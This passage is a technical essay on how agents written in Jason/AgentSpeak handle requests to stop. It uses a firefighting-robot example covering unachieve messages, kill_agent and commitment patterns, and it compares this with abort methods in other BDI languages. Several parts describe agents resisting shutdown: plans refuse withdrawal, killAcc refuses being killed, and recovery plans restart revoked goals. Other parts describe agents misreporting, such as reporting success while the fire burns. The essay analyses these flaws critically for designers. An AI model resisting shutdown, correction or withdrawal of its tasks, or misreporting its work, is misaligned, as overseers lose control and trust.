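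The first plan applies only when its context holds, so without the second plan it would not protect the commander's goal from strangers. If r2 asked r1 to drop that goal, the context would fail and the interpreter would use the next applicable plan, which is the default. Under Version 1, the default would drop the goal.

r1 may also have a reason to refuse the commander. If people are still inside on the south side, this plan, placed before the other two, keeps r1 at work and gives the reason:

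```
+!kqml_received(Ag, unachieve, douse(S), _)
   : people_inside(S)
   <- .send(Ag, tell, refused(unachieve(douse(S)), people_inside)).
```

The commander receives the refusal as a belief with r1 as its source, and the commander's plans can react to it, perhaps by sending a human to look. But r1 may be refusing because of a false belief. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting people inside, the commander cannot end the task with any `unachieve` message.

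The position of a plan also matters when it arrives by message. Based on its source code, Jason appears to add a new plan after all the others by default. If the commander uses `tellHow` to send r1 a better plan for `unachieve`, that plan would come after the default one, and the interpreter would normally never choose it.

### Closing the valve first

To stop safely, r1 has to do different things depending on whether water is flowing. Suppose it perceives `flowing(v3)` while the valve is open. The clean-up can then be a goal of its own:

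```
+!kqml_received(Ag, unachieve, douse(S), _)
   : .desire(douse(S)[source(Ag)])
   <- !stop(S,Ag).

@[atomic]
+!stop(S,Ag) : valve(S,V) & flowing(V)
   <- close(V);
      .drop_desire(douse(S)[source(Ag)]);
      .send(Ag, tell, stopped(S)).

@[atomic]
+!stop(S,Ag)
   <- .drop_desire(douse(S)[source(Ag)]);
      .send(Ag, tell, stopped(S)).
```

The first plan should come before the general ones so that it handles every withdrawal of a fire order by the agent that gave it. If r1 is still driving when the message arrives, the last plan applies and r1 drops the goal. If the valve is open, r1 closes it and then drops the goal, provided the hardware lets `close` interrupt `spray`.

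The earlier stop plan had to drop the goal before it closed the valve. Here the `atomic` label keeps the firefighting stack from running between the two steps, so the programmer can choose either order. The order matters when the valve sticks. If r1 drops the goal first and `close(v3)` then fails, the water keeps running and none of r1's plans is responsible for it. If `close(v3)` comes first and fails, r1 still has the firefighting goal, whose plan ends with another attempt to close the valve. Closing first seems safer here, but it means that a stuck valve also prevents r1 from giving up the goal.

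By default, the commander would not hear about the stuck valve. The 2009 version of the default plans includes a handler for failures in processing a message, which prints a communication error, but on the receiver's side. A plan in r1's own program can take precedence over this handler as well:

```
-!kqml_received(Ag, unachieve, G, _)[error(E)]
   <- .send(Ag, tell, not_stopped(G,E)).
```

As in the earlier failure plan, E is the kind of error.

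Even when r1 drops only the sender's goal, the clean-up can affect other people. If the deputy has ordered r1 to the same fire, r1 closes the valve for the commander but keeps the deputy's goal. The plan for that goal may already be past the step that opens the valve, in which case r1 would spray from a dry hose. Because both goals use the same valve, the stop plan should check whether anyone else still wants the fire out before closing it.

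### Finishing a critical step

Some steps are dangerous to abandon halfway, such as attaching a hose to a pressurised coupling. The programmer can have the firefighting plan add the belief `coupling(S)` before this step and delete it afterwards. The stop request then waits:

```
+!kqml_received(Ag, unachieve, douse(S), _)
   : coupling(S) & .desire(douse(S)[source(Ag)])
   <- .wait(not coupling(S));
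      !stop(S,Ag).
```

This plan has to come before the other plans for `douse(S)`. `.wait` has accepted logical conditions like this one since a release in October 2013. The plan then calls `!stop` instead of dropping the goal directly, because the firefighting stack may have opened the valve by the time the stop plan runs.

If the coupling step fails before the plan deletes its note, r1 will wait forever. A timeout on `.wait` would prevent this. Jason also lets a programmer give a subgoal a hard deadline in milliseconds, after which the interpreter posts a failure event. Either way, someone has to decide how long a dangerous step may delay a stop request, and the person who writes r1's plans is more likely to know a suitable limit than the commander.

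For a short step, the programmer can leave out the note and the waiting plan and make the step atomic:

```
@[atomic]
+!couple(S) <- align(hose,S); lock(hose,S).
```

In that case, a stop request that arrives while r1 is aligning the hose takes effect only after the hose is locked. Everything else r1 is doing waits too, including work unrelated to the fire. If the whole firefighting plan were atomic, r1 would finish putting out the fire before acting on the request.

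### When atomic plans cause trouble

A stop plan that waits for a critical step must not be atomic. If the waiting plan above were atomic, the interpreter would run no other stack while that plan waited, so the firefighting stack could never delete `coupling(south)` and r1 would do nothing. The arrangement shown is safe because the waiting happens in an ordinary plan and only the short sequence in `!stop` is atomic.

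Waiting for another agent's reply can fail in the same way, for a less visible reason. A single flag in the source code records whether the user has written any plan for `kqml_received`, regardless of the performative. If the interpreter uses this flag to decide whether to take the shortcut for `tell` and `achieve`, an override for `unachieve` turns off the shortcut for those two as well. A plan must then run to add r2's `tell` answer as a belief, and an atomic plan waiting for that belief would prevent the first plan from adding it.

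Losing the shortcut also affects the commander's orders. An `achieve` message now starts a plan, which has to attach the commander's name and then post the goal. Suppose this takes two steps, r1's stop plan is atomic, and the programmer has written it like Version 2, without checking first whether r1 has the goal. If the commander sends an order and withdraws it at once, this can happen:

| Cycle | Message that r1 reads | Step that r1 runs |
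|---|---|---|
| 1 | `achieve`, `douse(south)` | The achieve plan attaches the commander's name |
| 2 | `unachieve`, `douse(south)` | The stop plan attaches the commander's name |
| 3 | none | The stop plan drops `douse(south)` and finds nothing |
| 4 | none | The achieve plan posts the goal `douse(south)` |

r1 sets off for a fire that the commander has already called it away from, even though it read the messages in the right order. The stop plan's `atomic` label makes this worse by keeping the achieve plan from finishing in cycle 3. Making the achieve plan atomic as well would solve the problem, because r1 would then post the goal before it began the stop plan.

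With the shortcut on, the order would have become a goal in cycle 1, and the agent would have found it when processing the withdrawal. Debug mode also turns the shortcut off, so a programmer investigating a fault in how r1 stops may see a different sequence of steps from the one that caused the fault. In versions before 1.3.4 (2010), another fault left failed atomic plans among the agent's intentions.

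### Passing the request on to the second robot

When r1 drops the fire, r2 is still fetching the hose. To call r2 off, r1 has to remember that it asked. The firefighting plan can make a note when it sends the request, `+delegated(r2, bring(hose,S), douse(S))`, and a separate plan can use the notes later:

```
+!recall(Task)
   <- for ( delegated(R,G,Task) ) {
         .send(R, unachieve, G)
      };
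      .abolish(delegated(_,_,Task)).
```

The plans for `!stop` then need one more line, `!recall(douse(S))`, after the drop. For each matching note, r1 asks the robot concerned to drop its part of the work, then deletes the notes once it has sent all the requests.

The source of r2's goal is r1. If r2 obeys only the original requester, it will drop the goal when r1 asks but not when the commander does, even if the commander outranks both robots. A stop request then has to follow the same chain as the order, and each robot on the way needs a plan to pass it on. If r1 breaks down, no other agent can use `unachieve` to make r2 drop the goal. If r2 accepted `unachieve` from any agent, the commander could write to it directly, but would first have to know that r1 had asked for a hose.

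r1's report to the commander also says less than it may seem to. `stopped(south)` means that r1 has dropped its own goal, while r2 may not yet have read its message or may refuse. To report on the whole task, r1 would have to keep its notes until every helper had confirmed, and do the waiting in a plan that is not atomic.

### Replacing the default plans

A programmer who wants the same rules for every robot can replace the file of default plans. Since version 2.0 (2016), the setting `kqmlPlansFile` has determined which file the interpreter loads, and a second setting, `kqmlReceivedFunctor`, changes the name of the event. Both settings are in a user's properties file, so they apply to every Jason agent that runs with them. For a single robot, the programmer could instead override `loadKqmlPlans`, a method of the agent class.

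A mistake in these settings can leave r1 able to take orders but unable to drop them. If the interpreter cannot read the chosen file, the 2015 code only logs a warning and continues without the default plans. If the programmer renames the event but does not choose a new file, the interpreter skips the default plans without a warning. In both cases r1 can still receive orders through the shortcut, which needs no plan, but it lacks the plan it needs to handle a stop request. Testing r1 with a few orders would not reveal the fault.

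### Robots on separate computers

Jason's local infrastructure runs all agents on one machine. Programmers can use JADE, a platform that exchanges messages in FIPA's format, to distribute agents over several machines or connect them to programs not written in Jason. A table in Jason's FAQ translates the basic performatives `tell` to FIPA's `inform`, `askOne` to `query-ref` and `achieve` to `request`, but has no entry for `unachieve`. FIPA's `cancel` would be a poor equivalent, since under its formal definition the sender only reports that it no longer has the intention.

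The commander can avoid the problem by sending the stop as an order, with `.send(r1, achieve, stop(south))`. The message then travels as a `request`, which is also the message that FIPA recommends for asking another agent to stop. r1 needs one more plan:

```
+!stop(S)[source(Ag)] <- !stop(S,Ag).
```

The annotation in the trigger gives the plan the requester's name. If the annotation were `source(commander)`, the plan would be relevant only to the commander's messages. But `socAcc` now receives an `achieve`, so a rule that treats orders and withdrawals differently would also have to check the content.

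### Shutting down the whole agent

If r1 ignores the message, another agent can shut it down with `.kill_agent(r1)`, which ends the patrol as well as the firefighting. Jason's *Class kill_agent* describes the action as provisional and warns that any agent can kill any other, with no check on permissions. According to Jason's *Class stopMAS*, `.stopMAS` aborts all the agents and any simulated environment.

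Both actions can give advance notice. With `.kill_agent(r1,5000)` or `.stopMAS(5000)`, the shutdown comes five seconds later, and in the meantime r1 gets the signal `+jag_shutting_down(T)`, where T is the time in milliseconds. r1 can have a plan for this:

```
@[atomic]
+jag_shutting_down(T)
   <- .drop_desire(douse(_));
      for ( flowing(V) ) { close(V) };
      for ( delegated(R,G,_) ) { .send(R, unachieve, G) }.
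```

The drop comes first so that the firefighting plan cannot open a valve again during the notice period. The caller sets the length of the notice, and the documentation describes no way for r1 to extend it. If the valve takes six seconds to close, five seconds' notice is too short. The caller can also give no notice, in which case r1 cannot run its clean-up plan or withdraw its request to r2. r2's goal would then keep the source `r1` after r1 was gone. Since this source annotation is only a name, an agent later created with the same name could withdraw the goal.

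| | `unachieve` | `.kill_agent` | `.stopMAS` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ends | Goals that match the content | One agent with all its goals | All agents and any simulated environment |
| Notice before the end | None, unless a plan provides it | Optional, set by the caller | Optional, set by the caller |
| How r1 can decline | `socAcc` or a plan | `killAcc`, on one infrastructure | No documented method |

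Version 1.3.8 added the method `killAcc`, which returns true if the agent accepts being killed by the agent whose name it receives. A programmer can override it in the same Java class as `socAcc`:

```
public boolean killAcc(String agName) {
    return agName.equals("commander");
}
```

The method does not receive a reason or the length of the notice, but it can look up r1's beliefs, so r1 could refuse to be killed while water is flowing. That rule is riskier than the similar one for `unachieve`, because people are most likely to kill an agent when its plans have gone wrong, and a robot that wrongly believed a valve was open would also refuse.

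According to the release note, `killAcc` worked only in the centralised infrastructure, and the later notes up to version 3.3 do not mention extending it. If that is still the case, robots that run on separate computers through JADE cannot use it to decline.

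## Whether a revoked goal comes back under commitment plans

r1 can take up a goal again after dropping it. Some programs bring goals back deliberately, because a robot that abandons its task at the first setback is of little use. Williams's *Lecture 24* illustrates the difficulty with a story about a household robot called Willie. Willie agrees to bring its owner a beer, then decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and it brings a beer that its owner has already told it to forget. After another repair, Willie smashes the bottle on the way, because its specification lets it drop a commitment that has become impossible.

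The plan patterns that Hübner and colleagues published in 2006 let a programmer choose when a Jason agent may give up a goal. They also affect what happens when another agent asks it to drop one.

### Plans that keep a goal alive

A pattern takes the plans a programmer has written for a goal and adds others around them. For r1's firefighting plan, the pattern for blind commitment produces this program:

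```
+!douse(S) : douse(S).                    // already out
+!douse(S) : valve(S,V)                   // the original plan
   <- .send(r2, achieve, bring(hose,S));
      !reach(S); open(V); spray(S); close(V);
      ?douse(S).                          // is it out now?
+douse(S)  <- .dropGoal(douse(S),true).   // out early
-!douse(S) <- !douse(S).                  // recovery plan
+!douse(S) <- !douse(S).                  // fallback plan
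```

As a belief, `douse(south)` means the fire on the south side is out. The test `?douse(S)` makes the original plan fail if r1 reaches its end without believing this, and the recovery plan then starts again. The fallback plan applies when r1 knows of no valve, and keeps r1 trying until it learns of one. A blindly committed agent therefore stops pursuing a goal only when it believes it has achieved it.

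The other patterns add one or both of these plans:

```
Relativised     -wanted(S)   <- .dropGoal(douse(S),true).
Single-minded   +no_water(S) <- .dropGoal(douse(S),false).
Open-minded     both plans
```

Under relativised commitment, r1 also gives up when it stops believing that somebody wants the fire out, which was its reason for the goal. Under single-minded commitment, it gives up when it comes to believe that the goal is impossible. An open-minded agent gives up in either case. *Plan Patterns for Declarative Goals in AgentSpeak*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, gives the example of an open-minded agent that is heading for some gold and stops if it meets an obstacle or if the gold disappears.

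The patterns don't provide for clean-up. If r1 is still spraying when it sees the fire go out, the plan for `+douse(S)` ends the goal at once and r1 never runs `close(v3)`, so the water can stay on even when nobody has interrupted the task.

Hübner and colleagues built a preprocessor that adds these extra plans wherever the program has a directive such as `{ begin rcg("patrol","night") }`, which makes a patrol depend on its being night. Because the plans are added during preprocessing, a programmer may not see them in the source file, and someone adding support for stop requests later could easily overlook a recovery plan.

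### A stop request to a blindly committed robot

Suppose r1 runs the blind program and is driving to the south side when the commander sends `unachieve` for `douse(south)`. The outcome depends on how r1 processes the request:

| Method | Event posted | Attempts at `douse(south)` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `.drop_desire` | None | None |
| `.fail_goal`, as currently documented | `-!douse(south)`, with r1's existing stack | One, from the beginning |
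| The formal `unachieve` rule of 2007 | `-!douse(south)`, with no stack | Two |

`.drop_desire` generates no event for the recovery plan to react to, so r1 stops pursuing the goal. Blind commitment makes r1 persist through failures, but it doesn't prevent a drop action from removing the goal.

An agent with the recovery plan but no fallback plan can be harder to stop. The 2007 manual by Bordini and Hübner recommends the recovery plan for an agent that should persist for as long as it has an applicable plan. Under their 2010 rules, however, the agent persists even without one. If r1 knows of no valve, the interpreter responds to `+!douse(south)` by generating `-!douse(south)`, the recovery plan posts the goal again, and the loop continues. No plan with the trigger `+!douse(south)` reaches the stack, so `.drop_desire` finds the goal only while `+!douse(south)` is waiting as an event. In the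 blind program, the fallback plan always puts that trigger on the stack, where a drop can find it.

### Failing the goal restarts it

If a programmer uses `.fail_goal(douse(south))` instead, to give r1 a chance to clean up, the resulting failure event, `-!douse(south)`, triggers the recovery plan. Agent r1 then asks r2 for another hose and sets off for the south side again.

This also breaks the single-minded pattern. In 2006, `.dropGoal(g,false)` posted a failure event for the parent goal, not for g, so the pattern's own recovery plan for g did not run. Williams gives a later version of the pattern that uses `.fail_goal(g)` instead, and his diagram still shows the event going to the parent. Under the behaviour the documentation now describes, the belief `no_water(south)` would make r1 fail the goal, and the recovery plan would immediately restart it. The belief would remain but produce no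 further event, so r1 would keep trying to put out a fire without water.

An extra plan, placed before the recovery plan, prevents this:

```
-!douse(S) : no_water(S).
```

The plan that handles the failure has an empty body, so it finishes at once. The interpreter then removes the failed plan underneath, as Hübner and colleagues describe, and r1 doesn't try again. This suits a goal at the bottom of a stack, but if the goal had a parent plan, that plan would continue as though the fire were out.

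Williams's version of the recovery plan also posts `!!g` instead of `!g`, which starts a separate stack. Suppose r1's first attempt fails. With `!g`, the failed plan and its annotation `source(commander)` stay at the bottom of the stack while r1 tries again. With `!!g`, the recovery plan finishes, the interpreter removes the old stack, and the new goal has only the source `self`. If r1 lets only the agent that gave an order withdraw it, the commander can no longer call r1 off. The programmer can avoid this by copying the name to the new goal:

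```
-!douse(S)[source(Ag)] <- !!douse(S)[source(Ag)].
```

### A request to stop that starts a second attempt

The formal `unachieve` rule turns an accepted request into a `-!g` event with an empty intention. Neither the 2007 semantics nor the 2006 paper covers the case where the receiver has a recovery plan for that event, so the following result comes from combining the two.

As with the stop plan in the earlier example, the event `-!douse(south)` starts a new stack, but this time for the recovery plan. That plan posts `!douse(south)`, and since r1 still knows of a valve, the interpreter chooses the original firefighting plan:

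```
Stack 1  top     +!reach(south)
         bottom  +!douse(south)     // the commander's order

Stack 3  top     +!douse(south)     // the second attempt
         bottom  -!douse(south)     // the recovery plan
```

The rule does not change stack 1, so r1 now has two intentions to put out the same fire. If the commander sees no effect and repeats the request, r1 starts a third. The attempts can also interfere with one another. For example, stack 1 may close the valve when stack 3 is about to spray.

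The 2007 semantics deliberately leaves out plan failure, but a recovery plan can still run in it because the derivation doesn't need a plan to fail. The grammar allows a plan with the trigger `-!g` and a goal in its body, and the rule for events without a stack starts a new intention whatever the trigger. The ordinary rules for goals then apply to the goal in the plan's body.

The derivation also doesn't require r1 to have the goal. If r1 is patrolling and has never heard of the fire, the same request sends it there, provided it has the recovery plan. An agent that is allowed to stop robots but not to give them orders, such as a safety officer, could therefore give an order by sending `unachieve`. If r1 already believes that the fire is out, the first plan in its program ends the new attempt immediately.

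Jason's interpreter avoids the problem because its default plan for `unachieve` drops the goal without posting `-!g`. The problem still matters to anyone who builds another interpreter from the formal rules or uses them to prove that an agent will stop. The new interpreter could mark failure events with an error annotation, as Jason does. The recovery plan's trigger could then be `-!douse(S)[error(E)]`, which a stop request would not match.

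Hübner and colleagues explain the notation `-!g` by saying that the agent may need to drop the goal altogether after a failure, but their recovery plan never drops it.

### Other ways for the goal to return

Even when `.drop_desire` succeeds and no recovery plan runs, something else in the program may post the goal again.

A belief can bring back a dropped goal. The museum robot in the 2006 paper has the plan `+night <- !patrol`. If somebody drops the patrol at midnight, the robot still believes that it is night, but an unchanged belief produces no new event, so the robot does not resume patrolling until the next sunset. If a faulty light sensor makes the belief disappear and return, the patrol could resume within minutes. A plan triggered by a numerical reading, such as `+heat(S,T)`, might restart a goal with every new measurement.

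Maintenance goals, which are goals to keep something true, also have the opposite problem. Their pattern contains the plan `-g <- !g`, which runs when the agent stops believing g. The museum robot uses it to recharge when it loses the belief `battery_charged`. If somebody drops the charging goal when the battery is at 15%, that belief is already gone, so the pattern doesn't start the goal again and the robot may run until the battery is flat. The drop leaves the maintenance rule in place, so if someone recharges the robot by hand, the pattern will work again the next time the battery gets low.

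A parent plan can also bring a goal back. `.drop_desire(reach(south))` prevents this within a stack by removing the parent too, which is how r1 lost its patrol in the earlier example. `.succeed_goal(reach(south))` keeps the patrol, so r1 goes to the south side again on its next round. The goal may also come later in a plan that r1 has already begun in a different stack, and `.drop_future_intention` can remove that stack.

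Some pending goals are stored in the belief base, which the drop actions don't check. Hübner and colleagues have a pattern for tasks that an agent should do one at a time. The agent starts the first task and records the others as beliefs. If r1 used this pattern for fires, it could be working on the south side with `douse(north)` recorded for later. Dropping `douse(north)` then would have no effect, and r1 would start on it after finishing in the south.

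Dropping the active task causes a different fault. The pattern normally deletes its record of `douse(south)` when that task succeeds or fails, and the deletion starts the next task. `.drop_desire` removes the plan that would have deleted the record and posts no failure event. r1 would then still have the south side recorded as in progress and would never start on the north. With the 2006 form of `.dropGoal(g,false)`, the parent plan fails and the pattern's recovery plan deletes the record. A programmer using `.drop_desire` would need to delete it when handling a stop request.

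Finally, somebody may send another `achieve` message, as the deputy did in the earlier example.

| Route back | Does `.drop_desire` block it? |
|---|---|
| Recovery plan for an attempt in progress | Yes, apart from the loop described above |
| Belief that r1 acquires again | No |
| Parent plan in the same stack | Yes, by removing the parent |
| Later step in another stack | No, but `.drop_future_intention` may |
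| Task recorded as a belief | No |
| Another `achieve` message | Only if the new goal is already waiting when the drop runs |

To block the remaining routes, r1 needs to remember that the task has been called off. The stop plan could add `called_off(S)`, with this plan placed before all the others for the goal:

```
+!douse(S) : called_off(S).
```

r1 now ends the goal `douse(south)` immediately, whatever posts it. But the plan also blocks a legitimate new order, so the commander must be able to clear the belief before sending r1 back. Because the plan succeeds, a parent plan will continue with its next step.

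### Revoking the reason for a goal

Relativised commitment suggests another way to call r1 off. Instead of ordering r1 to put out the fire, the commander can tell it that the fire is wanted out, and later retract that statement. The messages are `tell` and `untell`, both with the content `wanted(south)`, and r1 needs two plans in addition to those for fighting the fire:

```
+wanted(S) : not .desire(douse(S)) <- !douse(S).
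-wanted(S) : not wanted(S)
   <- .succeed_goal(douse(S)).
```

This arrangement works well with several principals. Because `untell` removes only its sender as a source of the belief, r2 cannot withdraw the commander's wish. If the commander and the deputy both want the fire out, the first plan creates only one goal, using a test that Williams also recommends for avoiding duplicate desires. When the commander withdraws, r1 still believes `wanted(south)` because the deputy is still a source, so the condition `not wanted(S)` is false and r1 continues until the deputy withdraws too.

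The second plan adds a condition to the 2006 pattern, which reacts to any `-wanted(S)` event. In the formal semantics, an accepted `untell` posts such an event even if the belief has another source. Without the condition, the commander's withdrawal would end a task that the deputy still wanted.

The original pattern also has a timing fault, because it checks the reason for the goal only when the belief disappears. If r1 handles the events from a quick `tell` and `untell` in reverse order, it finds no goal to end, then starts to put out the fire even though it no longer believes that anybody wants this. The second plan will not run again unless someone repeats and retracts the wish.

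A check at the start of the goal's plans fixes this:

```
+!douse(S) : not wanted(S).
```

This plan has to come first. It ends any new attempt that r1 has no reason for, including one started by a recovery plan, a parent plan or a new `achieve` message. The plan for `-wanted(S)` is still needed to interrupt an attempt already under way. With both plans, the retraction stays in effect after r1 has processed it, whereas the default response to `unachieve` removes the current goal and leaves no record. Neither method helps if r1 reads the withdrawal before the original message.

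If r1 relies on `wanted(south)`, the commander should withdraw that belief as well as send `unachieve`. Otherwise r1 drops the goal but still believes the commander wants the fire out, so the check will let any later attempt proceed.

A more serious weakness is that `.succeed_goal` treats the withdrawn task as complete. In the feedback arrangement from the 2007 semantics, r1 pursues `douse(south)` inside a larger goal whose last step reports that the task is finished. If the commander retracts its wish, the interpreter ends `douse(south)` as a success and continues with that last step, so r1 reports that it has finished while the fire is still burning. Hübner and colleagues state that under their relativised pattern an attempt that ends always ends with success. This is true of how the interpreter treats the goal, but it doesn't mean the fire is out.

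The beer example has the same difficulty. A robot is going to the fridge because its owner wants a beer, but then the owner changes their mind. Ending the trip as a success lets the parent plan continue as if the robot had arrived, so the robot may try to take a beer from a fridge it has not reached. It would be safer to attach the reason to the whole errand, or to use `.drop_desire` in the plan that runs when the belief is lost. `.drop_desire` removes the parent plan along with the trip, so the robot doesn't try to take the beer or report success.

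Retracting a belief also works only for goals that the programmer has linked to it. `unachieve` can name any goal r1 has, including one received as an ordinary order, and Jason's default plan handles it, so the programmer doesn't have to prepare for it. If the commander used `achieve` to send r1 to the fire and r1 has no plan for `-wanted(S)`, retracting the wish changes only r1's beliefs. The belief is more reliable for a task that several agents may want and other plans may restart, provided the programmer has added the checks, but `unachieve` is more likely to work for an order that nobody expected to withdraw.

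## Stopping with clean-up in other agent languages

A Jason programmer who wants r1 to close the valve when it stops has to write that step into a plan for handling the message. The clean-up could instead belong to the firefighting plan, so that it runs no matter who ends the task or why. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) propose this for BDI languages in general in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*. They write that earlier work had mostly dropped the current plans and did not address clean-up.

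### Abort methods

In their example, a software agent called CALO helps Alice, an office worker, submit a paper to a conference. CALO reserves a paper number in the company's registry and tracks her progress on the abstract. It then asks her manager for clearance to publish while it tracks her progress on the paper. When Alice finds that she can't attend, she tells CALO to abort the task. If CALO merely dropped its plans, the registry would keep a useless number and the manager would go on considering a request that no longer matters.

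Each plan can therefore have an abort method, a program that runs if the agent must abandon the plan. The one for the clearance plan withdraws the request, and the one for the overall plan cancels the paper number. Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish aborting from failing. An agent that fails may still need the result, so it makes sense to try again, whereas after an abort the agent no longer needs the result, whether or not it could achieve it. AgentSpeak's formal `unachieve` rule does not make this distinction clearly, so a stop request could send r1 to the fire a second time.

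The procedure has one part for plans and one for goals:

```
To abort a plan P
   1. abort every subgoal that P is now pursuing
   2. when none is left, run P's abort method
   3. report to P's goal that P has failed

To abort a goal G
   1. abort the plan now running for G, if there is one
   2. when it has finished, drop G and try no other plan
```

An agent that aborts only a plan may choose another plan for the same goal, so a principal who wants the work to end must have the goal itself aborted. The order to abort passes down from the goal, but the abort methods run from the bottom up. In the longer treatment, *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015), CALO withdraws the clearance request, drops both subgoals, cancels the paper number and only then drops the main goal. If the agent dropped the parent's program too early,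 the children's abort methods would be lost with it.

To enforce this order, Thangarajah and colleagues translate the programmer's plans into CAN, a small abstract agent language. The programmer writes `FAb(P, PF, PA)`, which runs P, then PF if P fails or PA if the agent aborts it. Each running instance gets an identifier that includes those of its ancestors, so `[52,42,1]` is a child of `[42,1]`. The agent also keeps a belief that the instance is active and deletes it after any clean-up. An instance v drops its program and starts its abort method when `san(v)` becomes true:

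```
sa(v)    there is an abort order for v or for one of its ancestors
nac(v)   v has no active children
san(v)   ≡  sa(v) ∧ nac(v)
```

Harland and colleagues leave proofs about their version to future work and support it with worked examples and a prototype in Prolog.

Thangarajah and colleagues assume that abort methods never fail, are never aborted and finish in finite time, because otherwise the clean-up might need its own clean-up, and so on. They call the assumption pragmatic. If an abort method does fail, the agent stops running it and does nothing more about it. In the printed translation, however, the agent tries PF whenever the part before it fails, and that part includes PA, so a robot that couldn't close the valve in its abort method would go on to its failure method. This may be an accident, but a second attempt at closing a valve could be useful.

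Unlike KQML's 1997 `unachieve`, an abort method also doesn't try to restore an earlier state. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that many actions can't be undone, and that trying to undo one may do harm. The programmer instead chooses a stable state for the agent to aim for, so r1 doesn't have to reverse `douse(south)`, which could mean lighting the fire again.

### Closing the valve with an abort method

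CAN has no construct for messages, so this version of r1's plan treats them as ordinary actions:

```
douse(S) : valve(S,V) <-
   FAb( ask(r2,hose,S); !reach(S); open(V); spray(S); close(V),
        !tidy(S,V),          // if the plan fails
        !tidy(S,V) )         // if r1 aborts it

tidy(S,V) : flowing(V)      <- close(V); call_off(r2,hose,S)
tidy(S,V) : not flowing(V)  <- call_off(r2,hose,S)
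```

Suppose r1 accepts the commander's request and aborts `douse(south)`. Compared with Jason's silent drop, the results are:

| | Silent drop | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| On the way: the drive | The hardware finishes it | The hardware finishes it, and then the clean-up starts |
| On the way: the hose | r2 keeps fetching it | r1 calls r2 off |
| Valve open: the water | Keeps running | r1 closes the valve once the spray action ends |
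| Valve open: the hose | r2 keeps any goal it still has | r1 calls r2 off |
| The patrol | Continues | Continues |

The abort leaves the site in better order, but it may take a while. Harland and colleagues treat a basic action as indivisible, so the agent finishes the current one before it stops. A robot driving to the fire therefore arrives before it calls r2 off. If `spray(south)` is a single action that lasts until the fire is out, the stop request changes almost nothing, because r1 still puts out the fire and then closes the valve. To make r1 respond sooner, the programmer would have to divide the spraying into short bursts.

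The abort method also has to work at every point where the plan might be stopped. If the request arrives while r1 is opening the valve, that action finishes first. If r1 then chooses its `tidy` plan before it has perceived the water, it will choose the plan for a dry valve and leave the water running. To prevent this, the programmer could have r1 record that it is about to open the valve, then test for that record instead of the water. Thangarajah and colleagues expect the programmer to take the point of interruption into account.

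### Four states of a goal

A stop request may also arrive before a goal has a plan, or while the agent has put the goal on hold. In 2010 the same group published an account of a goal's whole life, in short form by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, and with the details by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*. A goal is always in one of four states:

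| State | Situation | Effect of an abort |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The agent is considering the goal and has not started on it | The agent drops it, since there is nothing to clean up |
| Waiting | A maintenance goal is watching for its condition to fail | The agent drops it |
| Active | The agent is choosing or running a plan | The abort methods of any running plan come first, then the agent drops the goal |
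| Suspended | The goal is on hold, perhaps with a half-finished plan | As for an active goal if there is such a plan, otherwise the agent drops it |

If an active maintenance goal has already started a recovery goal, such as recharging a battery, the agent aborts the recovery goal first. A single command therefore covers every case, whereas a Jason programmer has to know that `.drop_intention` does not drop a goal that is still waiting for a plan.

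Every goal also has a unique identifier, so r1 could abort its trip to the fire without losing the patrol's trip to the same place. Jason's drop actions can't do this when both goals are called `reach(south)`. But an aborted subgoal counts as a failed step in the parent's plan, so r1 would look for another way to put out the fire. To end the firefighting, the commander has to get `douse(south)` aborted, and to request this by identifier, it would need to know the identifier r1 gave that goal.

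Changes to a goal's state take precedence over all plan steps. Once r1 has decided to abort, it can't begin another ordinary step towards the fire, whereas under the AgentSpeak rules it could. The papers say little about how r1 would reach that decision. In the 2010 example, three robots search for survivors of an air crash. Alpha is on its way to help Bravo when Bravo sends a message that its survivor is already back at the base. The message only reports this fact. Alpha itself concludes that it should stop, so it aborts the goal of helping and resumes its search.

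The formal semantics in the longer 2010 paper omits abort methods. It gives `abort` and `drop` the same rule, which removes the goal and its plan in a single step. A programmer who implemented only that rule would get an `abort` that silently drops the goal, and would need the 2007 translation to add the clean-up.

### Stopping at once or in good order

An agent that cleans up keeps acting after its principal asks it to stop. Harland and colleagues define dropping a task as halting it and doing nothing further, and aborting a task as halting it with the option of a clean-up. A drop is therefore an abort with an empty clean-up. They think a drop may be appropriate when a goal has succeeded or become irrelevant, or when an emergency requires a quick response. Otherwise they generally prefer an abort.

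Emergencies are a good reason to skip the clean-up, since leaving the water running hardly matters if a wall is about to fall on r1. Success is a weaker reason, and one of their own examples counts against it. When Alice gets a promotion that brings automatic clearance, CALO no longer needs her manager's answer, but it still has to withdraw the request. Similarly, if rain puts out the fire while r1 is spraying, a plain drop leaves the valve open.

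The papers require an agent's clean-up to finish eventually, but they don't limit how much the agent may do during it. An abort method can be any program, including one that adopts new goals and chooses plans for them, so r1 could spend an hour carrying hoses back to the depot. The commander may also be unable to interrupt the clean-up. In the 2010 life-cycle, a goal whose abort methods are running is in a sub-state that accepts no further commands from the agent's deliberation. But the paper also states that a drop halts a goal in any state, and it doesn't explain which rule applies to a drop during clean-up.

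Whether r1 should clean up depends on why the principal wants it to stop. If the commander needs r1 elsewhere, it has good reason to let r1 close the valve first. If r1 has mistaken one building for another, its abort method relies on the same beliefs and may close the wrong valve. A silent drop avoids running more of a faulty program, but somebody else then has to find out that the water is running. The papers don't discuss a principal who distrusts the agent, but their agents can both drop and abort, so a designer could let the message state which of the two the sender wants.

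Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that an agent might later take the cost of aborting a task into account and commit more strongly to tasks where that cost is higher. This seems sensible when the agent is choosing between its own goals, but applied to a principal's request, it would make r1 hardest to call off when stopping creates the most mess.

When an agent suspends a goal, it first marks the goal and everything below it as inactive, so no further step begins. It then runs any suspend methods from the top down, and these can release resources or tidy up. A commander could have r1 suspend the firefighting, assess the situation, and then decide whether r1 should resume or abort. The programmer has to allow for a goal being cleaned up once when it is suspended and again when it is aborted. CALO withdraws the clearance request when Alice suspends the task, so the request is already withdrawn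 if she later aborts it. If r1 used the `tidy` plans for suspension as well, it would call r2 off twice, but it would not close the valve twice, because the plans check for flowing water.

### Cancelling a conversation in Jadex

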